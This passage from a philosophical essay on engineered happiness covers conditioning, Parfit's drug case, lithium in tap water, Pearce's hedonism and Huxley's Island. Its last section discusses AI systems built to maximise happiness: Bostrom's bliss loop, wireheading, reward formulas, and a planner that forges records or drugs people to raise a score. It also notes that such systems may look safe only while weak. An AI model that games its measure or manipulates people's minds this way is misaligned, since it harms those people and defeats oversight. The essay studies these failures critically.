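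Chomsky replies that if that were all persuasion involved, we could shuffle the steps of an argument and it would convince people just as well. Skinner also said that we change people's verbal behaviour, not their opinions. Taken literally, this would mean that a torturer who makes a man repeat that the earth stands still has changed the man's mind. Chomsky concludes that the theory is false if "reinforcement" has its technical meaning, and empty if the word means anything that people like or learn from.

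Giving someone a reason differs from rewarding them, and the difference matters for judging conditioning. A patient who stops smoking because her doctor explained the risk of cancer would have grounds to start again if the doctor turned out to be wrong. If the doctor had instead trained her to feel sick at the smell of tobacco, she would still feel sick after learning of the mistake.

Chomsky also argues that nothing in Skinner's approach rules out a police state, and he imagines a well-run concentration camp where nobody needs punishing because everyone can see the smoke from the ovens. This example is unfair, because the threat of the ovens is exactly the kind of unpleasant stimulus that Skinner wanted to remove. Chomsky's better example is a university that promotes only the professors who say what the planners approve of. It would punish nobody, and Skinner would have trouble explaining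 what was wrong with it.

But Chomsky's reply mostly concerns adults. Nobody can argue a toddler out of biting, so parents have to shape children before they can reason with them, and Skinner is right that they may as well find out what works. His mistake is to treat planning as the only difference between one upbringing and another. An ordinary child hears different things from her mother, her grandmother and the boy next door, and their disagreements give her something to think about. A single successful plan would remove those disagreements, even if every part of it were kinder than what it replaced.

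### Parfit's injection

If conditioning is wrong because it tampers with what people want, aiming to give people what they want instead of making them happy does not seem to solve the problem, though it might be the natural remedy. Parfit (1984) describes a case against this remedy in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*.

He imagines giving you an addictive drug. Every morning after that, you wake up with an intense craving for another injection. The craving is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes very painful if you go an hour without a dose. You never have to wait that long, because he keeps you well supplied. The injection itself is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and the rest of your day goes on as before.

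Parfit uses this example against what he calls summative theories, which add up all of a person's satisfied desires, weighted by strength, and subtract the unsatisfied ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you lose 3 points each day your wish not to be an addict goes unfulfilled, and gain 8 each morning you satisfy your craving. Your net gain is 5 points a day, or 1,825 a year. On a summative theory, whoever addicted you has done you a favour, which is hard to believe.

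If the desire theory of well-being ignored any desire that a person would prefer not to have, it would imply that great pain can't be bad for anyone. Someone in great pain desperately wants it to stop, but would also prefer not to have that desire, since without it the sensation would not be painful. The theory would therefore have to ignore the desire for the pain to stop.

Parfit thinks it is better to count only global preferences, which are about your life as a whole or a part of it considered as a whole. In his example of an addictive drug, you would prefer not to become an addict, and afterwards you would prefer to be cured, so the injection makes your life worse. This works well for his example, but only because the drug does not change how you view your life as a whole.

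If the drug had a second ingredient that made you delighted to be an addict, your global preference would switch to favouring addiction. When your preferences depend on what you choose, Parfit's rule favours the option you would be gladder to have chosen. If you would be mildly glad to have gone to a party but very glad to have stayed at home with *King Lear*, staying at home gives you the better evening. A woman in Huxley's novel who learned in her sleep to be awfully glad she is a Beta may be much gladder of her life than she would have been of an ordinary one. The rule then seems to favour conditioning her, though Parfit doesn't draw that conclusion.

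*The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper, imagines an extreme case in which minor brain surgery makes a person want everything that actually happens. The operation is a complete success judged by the patient's later desires, but looks terrible judged by her earlier ones. By the earlier standard, though, we should also regret losing our childhood wish to be astronauts. The paper proposes giving more weight to desires for things worth wanting, so that her new approval of the world's injustices does her little good. That may be correct, but it requires a standard for what is worth wanting that doesn't depend on what she wants.

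*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes another pill, which would make a happy person abandon their career, goals and loved ones but give them higher well-being over their lifetime. The essay argues that taking it could still be worse for someone who would rather honour the attachments they have. This is a good reason not to change an adult's desires, but a much weaker reason not to condition a baby, who has few attachments.

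### Satisfied customers

These cases are also a problem for the usual alternative to happiness policy. In his commentary on Johns and Ormerod, Brittan explains that Bentham would have liked a happiness meter, but without one, he and his followers looked at people's opportunities to satisfy their desires, and judged those desires by what people chose in markets and elsewhere. Economists call this method revealed preference. Brittan calls the doctrine behind it "choice utilitarianism" and prefers it to Bentham's original.

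Suppose Parfit's addict would pay £50 for each daily injection but is charged only £5. A standard calculation of consumer benefit credits her with £45 a day, although she wishes she had never started. An economist can fairly object that we should also ask what she would have paid to avoid the addiction. But the answer depends on the preferences she had before she was addicted, and a Delta never had other preferences as an adult. If he bought equipment for the country sports that the state had taught him to love, the calculation would count the purchase as a benefit to him. A recommender system that shifted its users' tastes towards whatever it had to show them would look equally successful.

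Melanie Powell, who wrote another commentary on Johns and Ormerod, doubts revealed preference for a different reason. She cites evidence that people make repeated errors, so their choices are a poor guide to their welfare. Better conditioning would solve that problem, because a thoroughly trained Delta might choose with perfect consistency.

So someone who rejects Layard's principle because of the Deltas can't simply adopt this one. It has an advantage over Layard's when people already have settled wants, because a government that respects their choices can't drug them against their will. It fails when the government, or anyone else, shapes what people want. A related worry arises even without a planner, when people stop wanting something they have gone without for years.

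### Whose values are their own?

L. W. Sumner would discount the Beta's satisfaction because it rests on values that are not her own. But if a value is mine only when I chose it, I must have chosen it in light of an earlier value that was also mine, and so also chosen. Going back far enough, we reach a two-year-old who had not chosen any values. By this standard, nobody's values are their own, so nobody has ever been authentically happy.

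The regress has to stop somewhere, and a value must be able to become someone's own even though it came from somebody else. One proposal is that this requires the people who passed the value on to have given reasons for it. Applied strictly, this rules out most of the values decent adults learned before they were four. The proposal works better if the reasons can come later, once the child is old enough to question them.

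Another proposed test is whether people still endorse a value after learning how they got it. The philosopher John Christman defended a version of this in 1991, asking whether a person would have resisted the process if she had paid attention to it. But she judges the process by the values it gave her. In *Brave New World*, the Director explains the sleep-teaching loudspeakers to students who grew up listening to them, and they dutifully take notes. Bernard Marx, a specialist in the method, is disgusted when he works out that 62,400 repetitions make one truth, but he was already a misfit. The test therefore catches only clumsy conditioning. Christman tries to prevent this by requiring that nothing has impaired the person's ability to reflect, but then the test depends mostly on that ability.

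It seems better to ask whether the person could still revise the value if she met a good reason to. This stops the regress, because it doesn't matter where the value came from. A mother who would never stop loving her son can pass if she can hear bad news about him and think about it. The test depends on her surroundings as well as her mind, since someone who could change her view after reading a book won't do so if the state has locked up the books. Openness is also a matter of degree, and people will disagree about how much is enough.

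### Loudspeakers, jingles and school lessons

Sleep-teaching passes only the test of endorsement. It fails the test of reasons because the Director believes moral education should never be rational, and it fails the test of revision because the state bans whatever might undo it.

Advertising is more mixed. A poster that gives the price of apples offers a reason to buy them, but a jingle doesn't. Still, a woman who learns that a jingle gave her a taste for one brand of cola probably wouldn't mind much, and she can try another brand, as rival companies will urge her to. A five-year-old who can't yet tell an advertisement from a cartoon is in a weaker position. Layard could therefore answer the Prospect reviewer, who asked why a ban on advertising to children should stop at twelve, by saying that the age may be arbitrary but adults are better able to resist. But that answer relies on people's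 ability to revise their wants, which Layard's principle doesn't value for its own sake.

Lessons in resilience can pass every test. In the UK Resilience Programme, which three English local authorities piloted from 2007, eleven-year-olds practised noticing a gloomy thought, such as that nobody liked them, and checking it against the evidence. A pupil can check what the teacher says in the same way. The lessons hardly made anyone permanently content either, since an official evaluation in 2011 found that the improvement in symptoms of depression faded within two years.

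In the soup lesson in *Walden Two*, as in these classes, the staff explain techniques and encourage the children to examine their own reactions. But complaining counts as a wrong answer, so a child who asks why supper has to wait has failed the exercise. Frazier admires "love your enemies" as a psychological invention that makes oppressed people less miserable, even if they don't get their freedom back. A school that taught a bullied boy to think more calmly about the bullying, and did nothing else, would be using the same invention. Resilience lessons leave pupils able to revise their views only if pupils can conclude that a thought was accurate and that something else needs to change.

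By this standard, some drugs are worse than some training. An addictive drug can leave its user unable to act on her decision to stop, while a good teacher leaves a pupil better able to disagree with him. But a mild dose of soma that wears off by evening leaves its user several hours a day to decide whether she wants it tomorrow. The Deltas' conditioning on the electrified floor is meant to last for life, and it begins before a child has any settled wants that conflict with it or any way to refuse.

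## Could a government supply mood technology in an acceptable way?

Someone who takes mild soma is free to stop only if nobody makes her take it. Many governments already pay for antidepressants for people who are ill. They could also offer a safe drug to healthy people who want to feel better, or give it to everyone without asking, as the World State's police do when they spray soma vapour over the rioting Deltas. Hardly anyone who hates the spraying wants to close psychiatric clinics, so the Brave New World objection must become weaker somewhere between drugging people without their consent and treating the ill.

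### Where treatment stops

The President's Council on Bioethics made the most thorough official case against engineered happiness in *Beyond Therapy* (2003). But it also thought antidepressants were often indispensable for severe depression, because they can restore a patient's ability to feel joy at joyful events and sadness at sad ones.

It is harder to say where treatment stops. The council discusses Sally, another patient of Tess's psychiatrist, Peter Kramer. Sally had been timid since childhood, and at 41 she had no close friends and had been stuck in one job for eighteen years. On Prozac she negotiated a promotion, went out with several men and married one of them. When her doctor suggested a break from the drug, she refused. Sally was desperate when she sought help, so she had a fair claim to treatment. But Kramer thought the drug had mainly changed her shyness, and people don't generally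 call shyness a mental illness. He argued that doctors must either widen their idea of illness or admit that they are medicating personality.

Stein (2012), in *Psychopharmacological enhancement*, describes two extreme attitudes to such cases. "Pharmacological Calvinists" tend to see low mood as a moral matter, while "psychotropic utopians" tend to see it as medical. He defends drugs for serious disorders and wants doctors to weigh facts and values in milder cases, where the facts are often sparse. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle which milder cases a health service should treat with drugs.

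The line between treating an illness and improving a temperament may matter less than it seems. If Sally wants the drug, knows the risks and can stop, it makes little difference to her which one her doctor is doing. It matters for deciding who should pay, and it matters much more if someone wants to medicate her against her will. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz coined the word "pharmacracy" in 1974 for rule by medicine, and in *Secular humanism and "scientific psychiatry"* he names Huxley among the writers who saw it coming. His warning applies to officials who call something an illness so that they can ignore what the patient wants, but not to Sally, who asked for help.

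A government can have a good medical purpose and still impose a drug. For example, some doctors have proposed adding lithium to drinking water to prevent suicides.

### Lithium in the water

Lithium is a metal found in trace amounts in rock, and so in water. In large doses it stabilizes the moods of people with bipolar disorder. In 1990 Gerhard Schrauzer and Krishna Shrestha compared 27 Texas counties and found fewer suicides where the water contained more lithium. According to Big Think, the suicide rate was 14.2 per 100,000 people in low-lithium parts of Texas and 8.7 in high-lithium parts.

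*Association between naturally occurring lithium in drinking water and suicide rates* (Memon, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) reviewed fifteen studies of this kind, covering 1,286 regions, counties and cities in seven countries. Combining eight of the studies gave a standardized coefficient of −0.27 for the overall suicide rate (95 per cent confidence interval −0.47 to −0.08). Where lithium (usually measured on a logarithmic scale) was one standard deviation higher, the suicide rate tended to be about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. In a simple regression, a link of that size would account for about 7 per cent of the variation in suicide rates between regions.

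The figure is fragile and shrinks to −0.17 when one study of nine Lithuanian cities is left out. Memon and colleagues also preferred results that did not adjust for other differences between places. In the Lithuanian study, adjusting for the ratio of women to men changed the coefficient from −0.91 to −0.28. In a study of 145 Italian cities, the adjusted coefficient was slightly positive.

The main problem, which adjustment can't remove, is that these studies compare places, not people. Inferring from these averages that lithium protects individuals risks the ecological fallacy. A county with lithium-rich water might also have close-knit villages, and the villages might be what protects people. The residents who killed themselves might have drunk mostly bottled water.

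The doses are another reason for doubt. Memon and colleagues cite an estimate that American adults get between 650 and 3,100 micrograms of lithium a day from food. Two litres of average Danish tap water would add about 23 micrograms. Treatment for bipolar disorder uses at least 170,000 micrograms, according to *Association Between Natural Lithium Exposure and Suicide Rate*. In one small trial, 400 micrograms a day improved the mood of former drug users, but a Dane would have to drink 34 litres of tap water a day to get that much.

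*Lithium in Drinking Water and Incidence of Suicide* (Knudsen, Schullehner and colleagues, 2017) avoided much of the problem with regional data by following individuals. The study used national registers to track 3.7 million Danish adults from 1991 to 2012, updated each person's estimated exposure when they moved, and adjusted for age, sex, employment and living alone. Of these adults, 14,151 died by suicide. The study found no protective effect of lithium, and if anything the suicide rate rose slightly with exposure.

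Knudsen and colleagues compared each Danish group with the people who had the most lithium, so a rate ratio below 1 means that people with less lithium had a lower suicide rate. Memon and colleagues remark that all the Danish ratios were 1 or lower, but this does not suggest that lithium protects against suicide. Danish water contained less than 31 micrograms per litre, far below the highest Texan levels, so an effect at higher doses remains possible. The researchers also estimated exposure from municipal averages without knowing what anyone drank.

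Later work has not settled the matter. *Lithium in Drinking Water as a Public Policy for Suicide Prevention* reports that Chile's lithium-rich Atacama region has a lower suicide rate than the rest of the country, while in Argentina the localities with the most lithium in their water had higher rates. Reviews also disagree on which sex benefits. Memon and colleagues found a statistically significant link for women but not for men, while Kawada (2022), in *Lithium in drinking water and suicide risk*, cites a 2021 analysis that found one only for men. *History of Suicide Prevention with Lithium Treatment*, a 2025 review, counts 27 studies with usable correlations. Thirteen found fewer suicides where there was more lithium, eight found a partial link and six found none.

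### Who may treat the tap water?

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that adding lithium to drinking water might save thousands of lives a year if the effect is real and harmless, but that nobody has tested the effect experimentally. Memon and colleagues would like trials in which some communities receive treated water. Such a trial would give a psychoactive substance to people who had not individually agreed to take it, so the ethical question arises before there is evidence that might answer it.

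The bioethicist Jacob Appel would add lithium to all American drinking water if further studies found no harm. A Japanese team led by Takeshi Terao called the idea an "easy, cheap and substantial strategy", according to Risen's *Lithium, Water, and Suicide*. Critics see this as drugging people without their consent, as *Involuntary Medication* argues in *First Things*.

Both sides compare lithium to fluoride, which many water companies add to prevent tooth decay. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, proposed judging fluoridation by its balance of benefit and harm, whether a less intrusive measure would work, and how much consent matters given the possible harms. Lithium currently does badly on all three. Even if lithium caused the whole difference between the Texan rates, about 18,000 people, including babies and pregnant women, would have to drink treated water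 for a year to prevent one death. Risen reports that the psychiatrist Allan Young warned that too little is known about long-term effects, even at low levels.

A government could also take a less intrusive approach and sell salt with added lithium next to ordinary salt, so that people could choose. But those most at risk of suicide might never buy it. In *Adding Lithium to Drinking Water for Suicide Prevention*, Ng, Sjöstrand and Eyal (2019) critically discuss another suggestion, which is to treat only the water of high-risk communities. This would medicate fewer people for each life saved, but residents might reasonably resent learning that the state had chosen their town for sedation, even at a weak dose.

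Defenders of lithium can use the reversal test against this resentment. Some Texans already drink water that naturally contains more than 100 micrograms of lithium per litre, and nobody proposes taking it out. If that level is harmless, critics need to explain why it would be wrong for a waterworks to add the same amount. They can answer that a government is responsible for what it adds, whereas nobody is responsible for natural lithium, and that a state allowed to adjust brains through the water supply for one good reason will find other reasons to do so. These are good reasons to require an open vote and strong evidence, but it is hard to believe that they would outweigh thousands of lives if such evidence showed that lithium could save them.

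Soma in the water would be much harder to justify. Lithium at these doses would probably change nothing that most people could notice, and its purpose is to keep people alive, which matters on any theory of well-being. Soma would change how everyone feels all day to make them happier, and many would not want that. Anyone with doubts about lithium has far stronger reasons to refuse soma. That includes people who think only happiness matters but don't trust a government to dose them.

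### Pearce's better utopia

Offering a mood drug to healthy adults is harder to judge. The British philosopher David Pearce has made a bold case for it. Pearce (1995) proposed using biotechnology to abolish suffering in *The Hedonistic Imperative*. He later discussed Huxley in an online essay, *Brave New World?*, which he dates to 2000 in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (Pearce, 2017). He thinks people wrongly judge all engineered happiness by Huxley's bad example.

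Pearce thinks the World State is not even very happy. Bernard Marx is chronically discontented, his friend Helmholtz Watson knows he could write something better than propaganda, and the state exiles its misfits to islands. The World State is also static, but Pearce thinks a blissful society need not be. Mildly euphoric people tend to talk faster and have more ideas, so he expects such a society to keep changing. *Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring* argues that the novel is a poor warning against enhancement because nobody in it is cognitively enhanced, and the lower castes are deliberately impaired.

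Pearce does not want everyone's mood fixed at its maximum. He wants to raise the whole range while keeping it responsive to events, an idea he calls "gradients of bliss". In simplified form, a person's mood is b + e, where b is their usual mood and e is the effect of what has just happened. Strong soma holds mood constant whatever e is. Pearce would raise b and leave e alone. With invented numbers, on a scale with no fixed top, the difference looks like this:

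| Event | Mood now | On strong soma | On Pearce's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend dies | −4 | 9 | 6 |
| A dull afternoon | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| A new friendship | 3 | 9 | 13 |

Jo Cameron, who has the FAAH-OUT deletion, has lived a full life with almost no anxiety, but her case doesn't show that anyone can build what the last column describes.

### Would learning, criticism and love survive?

Pearce's plan would preserve one kind of learning. Adding 10 to every option leaves their order unchanged, so a person who chose whatever felt best would make the same choices as before. She would still prefer the new friendship to the dull afternoon and learn which of her habits led to each.

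But people don't always compare all their options. Many start looking for a better job only when they can't stand the one they have. If misery prompts the search, someone whose dullest afternoon feels wonderful may never start looking. There may also be a limit to how good a brain can feel. If that limit were 10, raising a person's usual mood to 8 would make a good event and a magnificent one feel the same. Pearce therefore has to raise the limit as well as the average, and find something other than distress that motivates people. Both may be possible, but assuming so is a lot to assume.

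On criticism of the government, Pearce relies on different evidence. In *Totalitarian*, a chapter of the essay, he argues that unhappy people are easier to brainwash and that happiness is empowering. He says that rats and monkeys on drugs like Prozac become less submissive and either rise in the pecking order or ignore it. He admits this isn't decisive, because humans are not rats and good human studies were lacking. It does suggest that a happier person need not be docile. But a happy, confident citizen who would stand up to a bully might still have little interest in whether a distant ministry has done something wrong.

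In the same chapter, Pearce concedes that if people stop ageing and dying, the state cannot leave decisions about having children to couples alone. That would give a government more control over family life than almost any has now, so a lot depends on whether he is right that happy people won't become pawns.

Mood technology is hardest to make acceptable where it might weaken love. The President's Council on Bioethics describes St Augustine struggling to hold back his tears after his mother's death, and asks whether he should have taken a mood-brightener if his doctor had offered one. The council warns that "nothing hurts only if nothing matters", and fears that someone who suffers less than the loss deserves may come to care less about the person who died.

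Under Pearce's plan, a friend's death would still lower the mourner's mood by as much as it does now. She would miss him, want him back and stay away from parties. But her mood would fall only to 6, which in the table is better than a new friendship feels today. Someone who agrees with Kahane that grief is fitting will doubt that this is grief. Pearce could reply that the drop in mood is how she registers the loss, and that few dying parents want their children to suffer as proof of love. This is a persuasive argument that grief should hurt less, but a weaker one that it shouldn't hurt at all.

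### Happiness cut loose from its grounds

The council also argues more generally that pleasure normally follows from what we do and is a sign that it is going well, so we want the pleasure of playing baseball only if we are actually playing. A drug that supplies only the feeling separates happiness from the reasons for it. The council imagines a young man on Ecstasy who proposes marriage to a woman at a party. His feeling may be indistinguishable from love, but it isn't based on anything he knows or cares about in her, and he may not recognize it as his own when the drug wears off.

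This is a good argument against Ecstasy as a basis for marriage and against soma as a way of life. It works less well against Pearce's plan, under which people would feel happy about their friends and work, and even happier when these went well. The council itself accepts that Sally's happiness came from her husband and her job, though she would probably have had neither without Prozac.

The remaining disagreement is over how happy people should ordinarily be. The council objects to being happy "for no good reason", but it doesn't say how much happiness ordinary life gives us reason to feel. Pearce thinks natural selection set our usual mood to spread genes, so that level has no special authority. The council could answer that human beings are mortal and lose everyone they love, and that anyone who felt marvellous about this would have failed to understand it. But many people who do understand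 it are cheerful by temperament, and nobody thinks they should take something to lower their mood.

Pearce's argument about authenticity is weaker. In *False Happiness*, another chapter, he predicts that engineered happiness will feel more real than anything we know, and he wants designers to build authenticity in. In *Consumerist* he adds that our sense of reality can be strengthened or weakened. But feeling that life is authentic doesn't make it authentic, since a customer in Nozick's tank could feel the same thing just as strongly.

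Pearce has a stronger reply to the claim that joy needs misery for contrast. In The New Atlantis, Lawler (2004) reads the council's report as showing that intense human happiness is inseparable from intense misery. Pearce replies that people in chronic pain don't need interludes of pleasure to know that they are suffering. If people can feel misery without happiness, it is hard to see why happiness would require misery.

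### Huxley's second thoughts

Huxley came to think that a drug could be part of a good society, but in *Brave New World Revisited* (1958) he was still mainly worried. Tranquillizers such as Miltown had become very popular in the United States, and he thought a dictator could use similar drugs to make people content with servitude. Huxley wrote that the dictator would probably only have to make the pills available, since people already spent more on alcohol and tobacco than on educating their children. He also thought that people sometimes ought to be tense. But he expected the new drugs to heal as well as enslave.

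In Aldous Huxley's novel *Island* (1962), the people of Pala take a drug they call moksha-medicine, after the Sanskrit word for liberation. It comes from a mushroom, and adolescents first take it in a temple after a dangerous rock climb. A doctor explains that the drug offers only glimpses, and that it is up to each person to use them. When Will Farnaby, a cynical journalist, tries it, he feels bliss and then sees a terrifying vision of insects devouring one another. Moksha-medicine is supposed to make people pay attention, unlike soma, which takes them away from unpleasant facts.

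This answers much of the council's complaint, because people take the drug rarely and then return to work, marriage and grief. It is harder to know whether the insight is real. Pearce writes that future drugs could bring on spiritual enlightenment, "or at least the phenomenology thereof", and Will has no obvious way to tell whether he has had enlightenment or only the experience of it. We would have to see whether he lives better afterwards.

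Pala also uses some of Mond's methods. Mothers stroke their babies during feeding while introducing them to people and animals, so that the babies will learn affection, and the islanders cheerfully credit Pavlov. Doctors test young children for signs of future delinquency and treat some of them with capsules. But unlike the World State, which conditions children to hate books, Pala conditions them to love people and later teaches them to examine what they have been told. Huxley evidently no longer thought that drugs and conditioning themselves made the World State bad.

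Pala still needs people to work on its farms and in its clinics. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a world where technology can do every job and adjust every mind, so that pleasure is easy. Work would then lose its point, and so would much leisure, because nobody needs to exercise if a pill makes them fit. Bostrom takes pleasure seriously as a good, but thinks it leaves other questions open, such as whether a life is interesting. A drug could stop someone feeling bored even if their life stayed monotonous.

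He suggests that people could still have purposes that no machine could fulfil for them. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, so a robot that drops it in doesn't help. A woman who has promised to sing at her brother's wedding can't keep that promise by sending a recording. Some of these purposes are artificial, and the council might call them a poor substitute for raising children or fighting a disease. This complaint is weaker against a mood drug today, since its users would still have real diseases to fight.

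### When everyone else takes it

Even if people are free to refuse mood technology, they may come under social pressure to use it. The council feared a "mood-brightened society" in which students and employees take such drugs because others expect it. In 2003 it cited reports that as many as 20 per cent of students at elite American colleges had taken prescription mood-brighteners. Many of them were presumably ill, so the figure doesn't show that anyone felt pressured, but an anxious student might well notice how calm her classmates seemed. *Beyond Star Trek* describes a novel in which a government distributes a free drug called Boxín. Nearly everyone takes it willingly, and those who abstain stand out.

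*Beyond Therapy*, a review in Commentary, notes that the council compared mood drugs with steroids in sport. The comparison is only partly right. If every sprinter takes steroids, nobody gains an advantage and everyone bears the risk. A cheerfulness pill taken by every waiter would also give none of them an advantage in earning tips, but they may all have a nicer evening. The people who lose are those who would rather not take the pill, because they now look sullen beside their colleagues.

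A government that offered the drug could partly protect people from pressure to take it. It could forbid employers and schools to ask who takes it, let independent doctors supply it, and advise users to stop for a few weeks each year so that they could judge its effects while off it. It would also have to keep paying for therapy and decent housing, or the pill would become a cheap way to quiet people with good reasons to complain. These rules would answer most of the Brave New World objection, but some pressure would remain because no rule could stop customers from preferring cheerful waiters.

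Leaving the drug to the market would avoid some of the dangers of state control, but McCormick, replying to Pearce in *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, argues that the rich would get such technologies first. Public provision is the obvious remedy, but it would make refusal more conspicuous, because people could no longer say they couldn't afford the drug.

These protections work only for adults. Pearce expects genetic engineering to eventually do what drugs will do first, and he thinks we should not force our "toxic legacy wetware" on others once suffering becomes optional. A child can't consent to her genes, whether her parents alter them or leave them alone. If altering them were safe, parents who declined might have to justify that choice to an unhappy daughter. But if an alteration went wrong, her parents would have to explain why they chose it, and she couldn't stop it the way she could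 stop taking a drug.

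## Would a machine told to make people happy drug them?

Officials who supplied a mood drug could notice that something had gone wrong and change the policy. Some computer scientists have proposed making machines responsible for people's happiness instead. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin published an early proposal in 2001, and his critics replied that the machine would drug people or do something stranger.

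### Hibbard's loving machines

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, expected people to build machines far more intelligent than themselves within about a hundred years. He did not think laws could keep such machines safe, because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could look for loopholes. He wanted to give the machines emotions instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then permanently wire this ability into more intelligent machines that learn by reinforcement, which means trying different actions, receiving a number called a reward after each one, and gradually favouring the actions that bring the most reward. The machines would receive more reward when people were happy and less when they were unhappy. They would also learn to predict people's future happiness,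 health and wealth, and use those predictions as goals.

Hibbard himself foresaw that a machine maximizing average happiness might let unhappy people die. If the happiness of three family members is 8, 8 and 2, the average is 6, and it rises to 8 if the unhappy one dies. He therefore wanted the machines to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. He also warned that giving the machines any values in their own interest would be very dangerous.

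Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a small AI safety organization, raised other problems in an email quoted in Hibbard's May 2003 reply. He wrote that "euphoride", an imaginary happiness drug, would satisfy the machine's goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He later replaced the mannequins with tiny pictures of smiling faces and imagined the machine filling the galaxy with them. He added that the machine would appear to work as long as it was too weak to do any of this.

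Hibbard never accepted the point about smiling faces, but he later rejected his own proposal. By 2008 he had dropped smiles and wanted machines to value people's long-term life satisfaction. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that such a machine would modify human beings to make them easier to satisfy. The World State does this in its hatchery. A machine that can raise people to be content with very little doesn't have to drug them. Aiming at satisfaction over a whole life doesn't prevent this, because Betas are satisfied with their lives.

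### Bostrom's bliss loop

The best-known version of the argument comes from Nick Bostrom, who calls the problem perverse instantiation. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for a reading group on his 2014 book, describes it as a case where the AI does what you ask, but the easiest way to do it is unforeseen and destructive.

John Danaher's account for IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, goes through Bostrom's examples of a system that finds a new shortcut each time programmers correct its instructions. If programmers tell the system to make us smile, it paralyses our facial muscles. If they forbid it to interfere directly with those muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they tell it to make us happy instead, it puts electrodes in our pleasure centres and leaves them on a permanent "bliss loop".

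The results from rats and patients with electrodes suggest that this shortcut might produce craving and little pleasure. That is only slightly reassuring, because a system that really aimed at felt happiness would notice the difference between the two and look for something better, such as a drug like soma, which human researchers have failed to find.

The programmers can't avoid the problem by simply writing "happiness" into the code. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, points out that programming languages have no such term, so a definition has to end in mathematical operations and the contents of memory. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to supply one for artificial agents, leaving aside whether those agents feel anything. They define an agent's happiness at a given moment as

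r + γV′ − V,

where r is the reward it has just received, V is the total future reward it expected beforehand, V′ is the total it expects now, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Happiness is roughly how much better things turn out than expected. One of their examples is Mary, who gets a free drink on a plane and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small reward, but her expectations collapse, so she is unhappy.

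Under this formula, an agent that expects less can be happier than one that receives more. If we ignore the future, an agent that expects 5 and receives 6 has a happiness of 1, while an agent that expects 1 and receives 3 has a happiness of 2. Daswani and Leike note that an agent could keep its happiness permanently above zero by fixing its expectations below the worst possible outcome, though it would then make poor decisions. A machine that applied the formula to people could teach everyone to expect almost nothing. It is unclear whether human happiness works this way. Daswani and Leike tested the formula on smartphone data from a study of 18,420 people and found that it predicted reported happiness about as well as the sum of the rewards did.

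### Three things a planner could aim at

In all these examples, three things that normally change together no longer do: how well people's lives are going, how happy they feel, and the recorded score, such as a survey answer or the output of a smile detector. A woman who finds good friends will usually feel happier and give a higher answer. The score is useful because of this connection, but it becomes misleading if someone can change how people feel without changing how well their lives are going, or change the score without changing how they feel.

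Suppose a planner, which could be a government department or a computer program, has £10 million to spend on a town of 100,000 people who each score 6 out of 10 on all three measures. It can improve people's lives, alter their moods with a safe drug, or alter the records. The table shows how many points each method adds across the town, using invented prices.

| Method | Price of one point for one person | Lives going well | Felt happiness | Recorded score |
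|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve lives | £1,000 | +10,000 | +10,000 | +10,000 |
| Alter moods | £100 | 0 | +100,000 | +100,000 |
| Alter records | £1 | 0 | 0 | +400,000 |

(Altering the records stops at 400,000 points because everyone's record then shows a 10. This costs only £400,000.)

A planner whose target is felt happiness will hand out the drug. One whose target is good lives will improve lives, and one whose target is the recorded score will change the records. None of them has to be malicious or stupid, since each picks the method that does best by the measure it was given.

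The choice also depends on prices. If the drug cost £2,000 a point, a planner aiming at felt happiness would improve people's lives instead, and nobody could distinguish it from a planner aiming at better lives for their own sake. This is why Yudkowsky expected Hibbard's machine to behave well while it was weak. Tests would be reassuring only if they could give the machine the cheap options it might have later.

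Better auditing alone does not stop the planner aiming at the score from taking shortcuts. If inspectors make the records so hard to alter that each forged point costs £150, the planner can gain only about 67,000 points by forgery, so it switches to the drug, which gains 100,000. If the town then bans the drug, the planner goes back to forgery. It starts improving lives only when both shortcuts cost more than £1,000 a point.

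The word "wireheading" causes some confusion because people use it for both shortcuts. When Bostrom's machine puts electrodes in our brains, we are the wireheads, and the machine keeps performing its task. A machine can also wirehead itself by taking control of its own reward signal, which doesn't require altering anyone's brain.

The difference matters for the Brave New World objection. A hedonist would say the table is wrong to put a zero under "lives going well" for the drug. She might welcome the bliss loop if the bliss were real, but Yudkowsky would not. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he says he also values things like art, science, love and freedom, and doesn't want to become "a pleasure center in a vat". Both would object to forged records. But the forgery isn't evidence against happiness as an aim, because a machine that maximized a score for knowledge or justice could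 forge that score too.

### An official happiness index

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer did much of the early economic research on happiness, but they oppose making governments maximize it. They argued from 2007 onwards that once a happiness index mattered politically, governments and interest groups would manipulate it. Governments have already lowered unemployment figures by no longer counting some of the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce, and several European countries manipulated their budget deficit figures to qualify for the euro. Frey and Stutzer add that citizens would have a reason to misreport their happiness if they knew their answers would affect policy. Residents who wanted a new hospital, for example, might say they were miserable.

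A department that counts WELLBYs is working from the last column of the table. It could raise the average in easier and more respectable ways than falsifying answers, such as running the survey in early summer, asking about family before asking about life as a whole, or leaving out people in prisons and hostels. Officials might do these things without quite admitting to themselves why.

Frey and Stutzer base their prediction that governments would rig a happiness index mostly on incentives and the history of other statistics. Few governments have yet staked much on such an index, so there is little direct evidence of rigging. The prediction is still easy to believe, because it requires only that politicians want to be re-elected. An independent statistics office would be a sensible precaution, but it would only make rigging the survey harder, which is the last row of the table. A government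 that couldn't rig the survey but still had to raise the score would find the drug more attractive.

### The delusion box

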